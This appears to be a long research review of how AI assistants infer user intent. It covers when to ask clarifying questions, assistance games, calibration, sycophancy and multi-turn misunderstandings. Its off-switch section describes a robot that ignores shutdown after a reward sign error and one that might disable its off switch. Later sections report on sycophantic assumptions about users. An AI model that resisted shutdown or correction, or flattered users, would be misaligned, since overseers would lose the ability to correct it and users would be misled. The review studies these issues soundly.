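Suppose an assistant scores 1 for acting on a correct reading of the user and −1 for acting on a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for asking a question first. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting without asking, with confidence *p* in its best reading, is worth 2*p* − 1, which is more than 0.8 only when *p* is above 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask unless its confidence is above 90%.

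That threshold depends on the stakes. In general, the assistant should act once

*p* > 1 − (cost of asking) / (value if right − value if wrong)

If the assistant is about to email the text to a client and a mistake is worth −9, the confidence threshold rises to 98%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises assistants that use a fixed threshold, because it doesn't change with the stakes and developers have to tune it for each task.

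A question is worth less if the answer may not help. If the assistant would still choose the wrong reading one time in five after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, the same as acting immediately. Some questions reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. For example, the assistant might learn a lot about the user by asking whether they wrote the text, but still not know which sentences to cut.

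Acting first can also be better when mistakes are easy to fix. If the time and annoyance of correcting a wrong draft only reduce the value of the outcome from 1 to 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, which is more than asking is worth. But this holds only if the user notices the mistake. A user will probably notice that a summary has lost half its points, but may not notice that a rewritten function now discards duplicates.

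*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into REVOIR, a method for language models. A language model generates possible intentions in ordinary words and scores how well each fits the conversation. The method then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a question, updates the scores, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the penalties for asking, is higher than that of acting.

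On a household planning task with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR often acted first. Both REVOIR and the test use a language model to imitate users' answers, so these results depend on how accurate the imitations are.

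The calculation can go badly wrong if the assistant's confidence is wrong. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in a reading that is right 70% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 0.9 and asking 0.8, so it acts, but it gets only 0.4 on average when asking would have got 0.8. The opposite mistake loses less here. An assistant that reports 70% when it is right 95% of the time asks unnecessarily and gets 0.8 instead of 0.9.

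### Why would a machine accept correction?

In the example, the assistant chooses between readings of one request. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to a whole interaction, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. The paper proved that the robot can act optimally without the full history, using only the current state of the world and the probabilities it assigns to the human's possible goals.

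In one example, a human makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If the human considered only their own two items, they would make two staples. A robot that started with every preference equally likely and took this choice at face value would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but a robot that expects the human to teach it can infer that they want a mixture and make 50 of each, worth 50.

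When users write "make this shorter, but keep the examples", they add the last few words to make a misreading less likely. An assistant should therefore treat a message as something the user chose in order to inform it, and consider what else they could have written.

The same researchers then used an assistance game to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with 0 for switching off. If the human always makes the right choice, then waiting is worth the average of *U* or 0, whichever is larger in each case:

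E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The right-hand side is what the robot can get by deciding for itself. Waiting for the human is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. If the human switches the robot off, it learns something about what they want.

An assistant does something similar when it shows a planned edit and waits for approval. With values of 1 and −1 for good and bad edits, and no cost for waiting, the expected values are:

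| Assistant's confidence | Edits immediately | Waits, user never errs | Waits, user errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In this simple version, the assistant gains by checking with the user if the user is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. An assistant that reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would skip the check with the user who errs 10% of the time, even though checking would have raised its average payoff from 0.4 to 0.6.

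An assistant is sometimes right to skip the check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's goals only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn the goals, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

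### What if the true goal isn't on the list?

The argument for accepting correction assumes that the assistant gives the user's true goal a nonzero probability. Bayes' rule updates each goal's prior probability by multiplying it, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says or does.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in a robot's reward formula can remove its reason to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or +54. It then takes that action whatever the human recommends. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot calculates that being switched off would lose something valuable. Although it is uncertain about the human's preferences, it treats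 the faulty formula as certain. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the best possible gain.

Ordinary robots can misread what a person wants. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot's model doesn't include distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

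One remedy is to keep a "none of these" hypothesis. Suppose a user writes "make this shorter" because they want shorter lines, so that the text fits on a phone. Without that hypothesis, the assistant considers only tighter wording, at 70%, and a summary, at 30%. It tries both, and the user rejects both. If users reject the right kind of edit 10% of the time and the wrong kind 90% of the time, the two rejections cancel out and the assistant is back at 70% and 30%.

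Now suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability on "none of these", and that a user who wants something else would also reject each edit 90% of the time. After the same two rejections, that probability rises to 32%. If the user rejects another attempt at each reading, it reaches 81%. The assistant should then stop offering a choice between the two readings and ask an open question, such as what the shorter version is for.

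"None of these" is hard to use because it makes no predictions of its own, so someone has to decide how likely each piece of evidence would be under it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a related test, in which the robot estimates how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did. If even the best hypothesis explains it badly, the robot learns less from the correction, which would have helped with the table.

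Carey's robot makes its mistake in how it calculates value, so a "none of these" hypothesis wouldn't fix it. Carey argues that nobody could make a machine uncertain about everything that might matter, and prefers a simple rule outside the calculation. If the robot always obeys the shutdown command, its average result in the example rises to 0.9, though the problem returns if it can avoid situations where the command works. For an assistant, the equivalent is a harness that blocks file deletion without the user's approval, however confident the model is. The harness works even when the model's probabilities are wrong, so it is probably worth having alongside them.

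### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-style game in which an assistant helps someone build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without seeing the plan.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the goal separately from choosing what to do. One output of its neural network gives a probability for each type of block at each location, and another predicts the human's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

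With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

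This is good evidence that separating the user's goal from the choice of action can work on a large scale. But a house made of blocks is an unusually convenient goal, because the network can give some probability to every possible arrangement. Nobody can list everything a user might mean by "make this shorter". Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a language model with an assistance game but didn't try it.

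In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found efficient methods for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have to learn each other's signals. In the long run, the pair gets at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have gotten. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every game unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, though particular games may be much easier. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm, which users won't do.

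### Finding the inference that went wrong

When a user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that it made a mistake, but not where. Starting again would throw away everything it got right. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) developed a method called Loci for working out which earlier inference to doubt. The idea is that each thing the user might want implies which of the assistant's inferences were wrong.

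Suppose a user booking a flight says, in three separate messages, that they can't leave before 6 p.m., that they want a direct flight, and that they can pay up to £200. The assistant misreads the first message and records "leaves before 6 p.m.", but gets the other two right. Flight A leaves at 2 p.m., is direct and costs £160, so the assistant proposes it, and the user says no.

Loci now considers every other flight. It assumes that each inference had, say, a 90% chance of being right. A flight gets a factor of 0.9 for each inference it fits and 0.1 for each one it contradicts:

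| Flight | Departs | Stops | Price | Inferences it contradicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 p.m. | None | £150 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| C | 9 p.m. | None | £180 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| D | 10 a.m. | One | £120 | Direct | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| E | 8 p.m. | None | £260 | Time and price | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.252, and dividing by this total turns them into probabilities *b*. The probability that an inference is wrong is the sum over the flights that it rules out:

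P(inference *i* is wrong) = Σ *b*(flight), over flights that contradict *i*

The probability that the inference about the time is wrong is (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 68%. The probability is 32% for the inference about the direct flight and 4% for the one about the price. These add up to more than 100% because two inferences can both be wrong, as they would be if the user wanted flight E.

Loci then looks at the inference most likely to be wrong. If that probability is low, it keeps all its inferences. If it is moderate, Loci checks with the user, and if it is high, Loci deletes the inference without asking. With cut-offs of 40% and 80% (chosen for this example), the assistant asks whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. The user says no, so the assistant drops that inference. The next most doubtful inference has a 32% chance of being wrong, so the assistant keeps the rest, which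 leaves flights B and C.

The calculation doesn't use the wording of the user's messages. The time looks doubtful because a mistake there would explain more of the available flights. With a different timetable, the assistant might have doubted the direct flight first. A person would probably reread "not before 6 p.m." and see the problem. The method allows a lower starting figure for some inferences, so a developer could use one when a message is ambiguous.

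Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on games of twenty questions. When they corrupted about half of the assistant's inferences, the inference Loci rated most likely to be wrong was wrong in 74% of failed games, compared with 63% for a simpler method that assumes a single error. When errors were rare, the two methods did about equally well. In free conversations, Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. There, Loci needed 8.1 further interactions on average to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent inferences first and 41.8 for starting again.

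They also had Llama rank its own inferences by how likely they were to be wrong. When the assistant checked each suspect inference with the user, it needed 21.2 further interactions with Llama's ranking and 12.5 with Loci's. The model may repeat its original misreading when it looks for the error, and it may also trust its own conclusions too much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models had almost no confidence in some wrong answers when they came from the user, but up to 60% confidence when the answers were the model's own.

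Loci was less useful for finding hotels and restaurants. It needed 2.6 interactions, fewer than the 3.2 for starting again but more than the 2.1 for deleting every doubtful inference. Checking before deleting isn't worthwhile here, because the assistant can quickly recover anything it wrongly deletes by asking a question such as "which area?"

Loci's main limitation is that it assumes what the user wants is on a finite list and doesn't change. If the right flight isn't on the list (the missing-hypothesis problem), Loci will still divide 100% of the probability among the others and may flag a correct inference as the mistake. If the user has changed their mind, there may be no mistake to find. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose new candidates during the conversation, but they haven't tested this.

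### Is a model's confidence about its user calibrated?

All of these methods need the assistant's probabilities to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a language model's confidence can appear in the probabilities it gives to words, in what it states, or in how it behaves, and that these can differ.

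The available measurements for inferences about people are mostly discouraging. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested whether models could predict which posts people in Luxembourg would like next. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time, less often than a simple method based on each person's past rate of likes (59%). Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and nearly as high when it was wrong. To measure calibration, the researchers used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

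ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The result was 0.20, so the model's confidence was off by 20 percentage points on average. It would have scored better on another measure, the Brier score, by always answering 50%.

Stronger models can have the same problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether the answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a figure such as 90% depended more on which model gave it than on the author.

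Training may be partly responsible. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that models are often well calibrated before developers train them to be helpful and safe, and less so afterwards. It also reports that no major model release since GPT-4 has included an explicit calibration evaluation.

Training seems able to improve how a model represents its uncertainty about users, at least in a simple setting. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models*, studied versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds, learning from each choice. A version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with about a third for the original model. It also tended to be unsure in the same cases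 as the Bayesian assistant (a correlation of 0.61). A version trained on the users' actual choices did worse on both measures (69% and 0.30). However, the users' preferences were four fixed numbers, far simpler than what someone wants from a piece of writing.

The probabilities also have to stay accurate as the conversation goes on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably update by Bayes' rule without reasoning first. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as play went on. Talking to the user may also bias a model's judgement. The seven open models in *BayesBench* (2026) judged social situations more in the user's favour when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence.

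A calibrated model may still not act on its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models scored lower than they would have by using that confidence to decide when to answer. An assistant could similarly report 70% confidence in its reading of "make this shorter" and go ahead anyway.

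None of these studies checked an assistant's stated confidence in its reading of a real user's intention against the user's own account. Researchers could do this by having people write down what they want before they make an ambiguous request. If readings given 95% confidence were right 70% of the time, a developer could correct the 95% to 70%, and the assistant in the worked example would then ask its question. *Conf-Profile* (2025) includes a calibration step for inferred traits such as age and occupation. Correcting confidence in this way works only if the model is more confident when it is right. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, as with most of the models that judged authors' ages, every reading would get the same corrected figure, and the assistant would either always ask or never ask about requests with the same stakes.

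## Do assistants notice when they have misread the user?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move their meeting with Sam to Thursday. The calendar has meetings with two different Sams, and the assistant moves the wrong one. It may have missed that there were two. It may have noticed both and picked one without mentioning it. Or it may have written "You have meetings with Sam Lee and Sam Ortiz" and then moved Sam Lee's anyway. A developer would have to get the assistant to spot the ambiguity in the first case, mention it in the second, and wait for an answer in the third. Many tests don't distinguish these failures because they score only the final result, which is equally wrong in all three cases.

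### What models assume the user wants

An assistant can also misread what kind of reply someone wants. A person who asks "Did I do the right thing?" may want an honest verdict or some comfort. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Verbalized Assumptions, which shows a model a user's message and asks it for three possible descriptions of the user's state of mind, each with a probability. For example, given a forum post asking whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave 50% to annoyance at needless restrictions, 30% to seeking justification and 20% to rebelling against social norms.

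On three sets of personal-advice questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers, appearing in 12% to 16% of them on average. On forum posts whose authors were in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chatbot conversations, by contrast, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

Free descriptions are hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. They expected higher scores on six dimensions, including seeking validation, seeking emotional support and being right, to go with more sycophancy, and higher scores on the other three (seeking information, practical help or objectivity) to go with less. When a user wrote that her boyfriend had deleted all his photos of her, GPT-4o scored her 0.8 for seeking validation and 0.85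 for seeking emotional support. The best models' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of the same messages (an AUC of about 0.72).

Stating an assumption didn't make the models question it. Asking for the scores first could even make the reply that followed more sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the assumptions inside models by training linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the larger model, the probes separated high scores from low ones well, with an average AUC of 0.85 for Llama's own scores. But they did nearly as well at predicting GPT-4o's scores (0.82) and Gemini's (0.81) from Llama's activations. The probes may therefore detect something about the message that any good reader would pick up, rather than an assumption particular to Llama.

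Steering gave better evidence that these directions affect the replies. The researchers steered the model along each probe's direction and graded its replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem. Steering away from "seeks emotional support" and similar assumptions reduced validation and usually indirectness. Steering towards "seeks information" reduced validation and slightly reduced acceptance of the user's framing. A separate model rated the replies' overall quality at most about 10% lower with this steering, compared with over 50% lower when the researchers steered directly against sycophancy.

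Steering towards "seeks objectivity" should have reduced sycophancy, but it made replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct. A model that assumes the user wants objectivity may present both sides and avoid a verdict, which doesn't help someone who asked whether they were in the wrong. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy, perhaps because changing the model's assumptions about the user doesn't give it facts it lacks.

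### Do people want reassurance from an AI?

Cheng and colleagues think models assume that users want validation because they learned from conversations between people, who expect different things from a machine. To test this, they wrote 48 pairs of questions. One version in each pair hints at a wish for reassurance ("Does my resume look okay? I'm embarrassed by it"), and the other asks for an assessment. They added 50 questions from the forum. Three crowdworkers labelled each question, choosing whether it called for information, reassurance or empathy. The table shows how often they chose reassurance or empathy:

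| Questions | No AI mentioned | Addressed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that hint at reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Forum questions | 68% | 54% |

Mentioning an AI made almost no difference in the versions that asked for an assessment. The models' average score for seeking validation was above 0.72 on both sets in the table, so the models seem not to have adjusted for the user talking to an AI.

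The comparison is flawed because the crowdworkers answered different questions in the two conditions. In one, they judged what the asker was seeking, while in the other, they imagined asking an AI themselves and reported what support they would *expect*. Someone might want comfort but expect only facts from a machine. A further task used better-matched wording, describing the same texts either as messages or as messages to an AI. People again saw more demand for information and practical help in messages to an AI, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

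Even with an AI, most answers in the table favoured reassurance or empathy. A model that assumes the user wants comfort would be right slightly more often than not on these questions, but it makes that assumption too often. Even when the user does want comfort, that doesn't justify telling them they were right when they weren't.

### Goals the user never stated

Users also leave out goals because they are mistaken about the situation, like the bank customer whose rent payment triggered overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan built such cases from 500 standard planning problems. They made two copies of each problem, one for the assistant and one for the user. They removed one to five goals from the assistant's copy and added two to four false facts about the starting situation to the user's copy. They kept a pair only if the false facts made the user's plan shorter and that plan failed in the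 real situation.

In one example with toy blocks, the user wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, but states only the first goal. The plan the user expects still contains steps for the other two. A model can therefore look for steps that the stated goal doesn't require and try to work out what they are for.

Sikes and Sreedharan first asked models to name all the goals directly. They then had the models ask questions, which a DeepSeek model answered in the role of the user, before naming the goals again. The table shows how often a model found every hidden goal without adding false ones:

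| Type of problem | Gemma-4-26B, before → after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, before → after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% → 55% | 27% → 35% |
| Preparing snacks | 24% → 32% | 25% → 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% → 42% | 45% → 45% |
| Exploring with rovers | 29% → 39% | 56% → 52% |
| Taking satellite images | 8% → 9% | 15% → 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma with every type of problem but made little difference to Qwen outside the block problems. After hearing the answers to its questions, Qwen also added goals the user didn't have in 36% of its responses, up from 11%.

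DeepSeek's answers sometimes listed all the user's goals, so the other model only had to copy them, and sometimes contained false information. Gemma's gain may therefore overstate how well it inferred those goals, and Qwen might have done better with a more careful respondent.

No model asked a question until Sikes and Sreedharan told it to. This is only weak evidence that the models hadn't noticed anything missing, because the first prompt told them to name the goals, and they did.

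### Repairing a misunderstanding

People usually deal with misunderstandings by talking about them, which conversation researchers call repair. With the two Sams, the assistant, as the listener, could start the repair by asking "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" before it moves a meeting. If it has already moved Sam Lee's meeting, the user can start the repair by saying "No, I meant Sam Ortiz." The assistant then has to put Sam Lee's meeting back as well as move Sam Ortiz's.

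Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested both kinds of repair with 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows with minus six crayons in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96, whereas a helpful listener would ask about the minus sign.

After each answer, the researchers challenged the model in one of three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether it was sure of its specific answer, or suggested 36, which was never the right answer. The ranges in the table cover the three challenges:

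| Model | Recognised that a problem was unsolvable | Mentioned the trouble when it answered anyway | Kept a right answer to a solvable problem | Corrected a wrong answer to an unsolvable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 60% | over 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 70% | 98% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18% | 53% | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 42% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
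| Mistral 7B | 40% | 47% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a right answer to a solvable problem, but they also kept most of their wrong answers. GPT-4o repeated between 72% and 77% of its wrong answers, so when it repeats an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

When challenged, DeepSeek corrected about half of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems. It also gave up between 31% and 43% of its right answers to solvable ones, so the user would have to know which answers to challenge.

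Claude had the best balance when the user only asked whether it was sure, keeping almost all its right answers to solvable problems and correcting 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude corrected only 13% of those wrong answers and replaced 39% with a different wrong answer. Mistral was easier to sway and abandoned over a third of its right answers to solvable problems after the same suggestion.

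The middle column covers replies that point out a problem but answer anyway. For example, a reply might explain that a number of crayons can't be negative and still end with −96. A user who reads the whole reply sees the warning, but it is lost when a program extracts only the final answer. The figures are approximate because they come from a simple word-based classifier that was right 75% of the time. The prompts also told models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to give a number.

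There is less evidence about how misunderstandings are repaired in real conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) reports that the odds of users having to clarify something after a misunderstanding were almost three times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT in conversations about finance, and about 2.5 times as high in conversations about health. The comparison accounts for the topic and for features of the prompts and replies, but users chose their own chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users. Users may also have been more willing to correct Gemini.

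### Early guesses that persist

An assistant that guesses wrongly may get another chance when the user adds information. Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. The assistant answers three hours. In the next message, the user mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the assistant should revise its answer.

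*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on this problem and 599 other tasks. A simulated user revealed one piece of information per message. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole task at once. When they received the same pieces together in one message, they reached 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

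The models' own early answers seem to be part of the problem. On code and maths, the average score was 31 out of 100 when a model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Correct programs written in these conversations were also 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, possibly because the models were patching old attempts instead of starting again. The timing result is only a correlation, and a vague opening message could both lead to an early guess and make the task harder.

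Tests in which the user repeats the information give stronger evidence. On four types of task, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions and 59 when it received them in pieces. If the user restated everything in a final message, the score rose to 77. Although that message contained all the information, GPT-4o still did worse than when it received complete instructions at the start.

The simulated users only added the next detail and never said that an answer was wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can take such a follow-up as a sign that the user accepted the previous answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues reran four of the tasks on newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 93 with complete instructions and 49 in conversation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95 and 61.

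Liu and colleagues also argue that reasoning cannot recover information the user hasn't given. That explains why an early guess may be wrong, but not why errors remain after the last message, when these users have given everything. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 54 to 57.

Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who revealed details gradually, revised some of them and switched between related tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99% to 80.5%, slightly more than the older GPT 5.1's fall from 98% to 82%. GPT 5.5's score on software engineering fell less, from 86% to 80%. A model's ability to keep up with a user may therefore improve in one kind of work and not in another.

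A change that the user considers and rejects can do as much damage as one they accept. In an example from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, a user is buying four bags for $300, suggests buying two instead, and then decides to keep four. The answer should still be $300. The researchers compared four versions of 414 tasks on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

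| What happens in the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user reveals the task in pieces | 55.4% |
| The user also asks two questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Accuracy was 91.7% when the same tasks were given in a single message, so most of the loss came from spreading them over several messages. But a rejected proposal also reduced accuracy, to 84.2%, when the whole exchange was in one message. The new errors in conversations often contained the rejected or replaced detail, so the models seem to have treated details the user had mentioned as details the user wanted.

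Length alone could also cause trouble in longer conversations. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations of equal length. The average score was 0.78 when the model received the final task in one message, and 0.73 when it received the task first and then many messages that changed nothing. When the user revised the task during the conversation, the average was 0.47. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18% of tasks, compared with 59% when it received the final task directly.

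In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the correct list of the user's current requirements alongside the conversation. Its score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below 0.78, so some errors remain even when the model doesn't have to work out what the user now wants. The Loci method of Morosini and colleagues identifies the faulty inference, but that may not be enough if conclusions that depended on it remain in the conversation.

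### How often do assistants ask?

Laban and colleagues didn't tell the models that information was missing, so their test shows what the models did by default. For database queries and tool calls, the models usually attempted a full answer to the first message, even though it contained only part of the task.

Several coding benchmarks from 2026 instead prompt the agent to ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks ambiguous, for example by removing a necessary constraint or using vague terms, and tells the agent to ask if anything is unclear. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent plays a freelancer who questions a client before writing any code. A system prompt that says to look for ambiguity helps the agent notice it, so these set-ups can show whether an agent asks good questions but not how often it would ask without that prompt.

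The number of questions an assistant asks isn't a good measure either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had models question a simulated user about underspecified software tasks. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task on average, and a model trained to ask questions achieved about the same success rate (36.8%) with 3.0. GPT-5 presumably asked some questions that didn't matter or that the user couldn't answer. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents sometimes ask about details the user has already given, so it scores them on both asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. Its method for selecting questions beat the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands on this combined score.

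*CLEAT* (2026) measures separately how often an agent asks about vague instructions and how often it correctly judges whether any instruction, vague or clear, needs a question. Its specially trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged 84% of all instructions correctly. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second if half the instructions were clear. Agents in the study that asked at similar rates differed substantially in judgement. How often an assistant should ask also depends on how serious a mistake would be, which neither measure includes.

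### Which tests tell the failures apart?

The tests differ in which parts of the process they can see:

| Test | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable maths problems (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Mentioning a problem but answering anyway, from saying nothing | Missing the problem, from detecting it silently |
| "Are you sure?" (Lachenmaier and colleagues) | Correcting wrong answers, from changing any answer under pressure | Correcting a real mistake, from a lucky change |
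| Correct requirements supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | Not knowing what the user now wants, from failing to follow it | Whether the model would have noticed the change by itself |
| Vague and clear instructions (*CLEAT*) | Asking when necessary, from asking all the time | Missing the ambiguity, from detecting it silently |
| Task revealed in pieces (Laban and colleagues) | Trouble with the conversation, from trouble with the task | Any of the three failures, if only the final score counts |

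An assistant that missed the second Sam on the calendar is hardest to distinguish from one that noticed both and said nothing, because the two can give identical replies. A researcher could make two copies of the conversation, let the assistant reply as usual in one, and ask it in the other whether the request could refer to more than one meeting. If the assistant names both Sams only when asked, it had the information it needed to notice the ambiguity. But the question might have prompted it to check the calendar for the first time.

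With an open model, researchers could avoid that problem by reading the activations before the reply begins. They could train a probe to distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones, then check whether it detects ambiguity when the model doesn't mention it. Both sets of requests would need calendars with two Sams, because otherwise the probe could score well by detecting a repeated name. The clear requests would include a surname or another detail that shows which Sam the user means. The researchers would then have to steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether the assistant starts asking for clarification.

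## Which system designs keep the user's mind as a separate record?

A language model normally reads the facts and the user's beliefs in one prompt and represents both in the same activations, so it can easily mix them up. A developer can store the user's beliefs and intentions separately in their own prompt, a data structure outside the model, a second model, or an extra component inside the network. Researchers have tested most of these designs only on stories about characters. The main exceptions are assistants that keep a written profile of each user.

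### Filtering the story first

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, a method that splits a false-belief question into two prompts. Suppose a barista makes a customer's latte with whole milk, a colleague swaps the milk for oat milk without her noticing, and she then adds cinnamon. The first prompt gives the model the whole story and has it list the events the barista knows about. The second gives it only those events, along with the question of what kind of latte she thinks the customer got. The oat milk is no longer in the text, so the model can't mistakenly include it in her belief.

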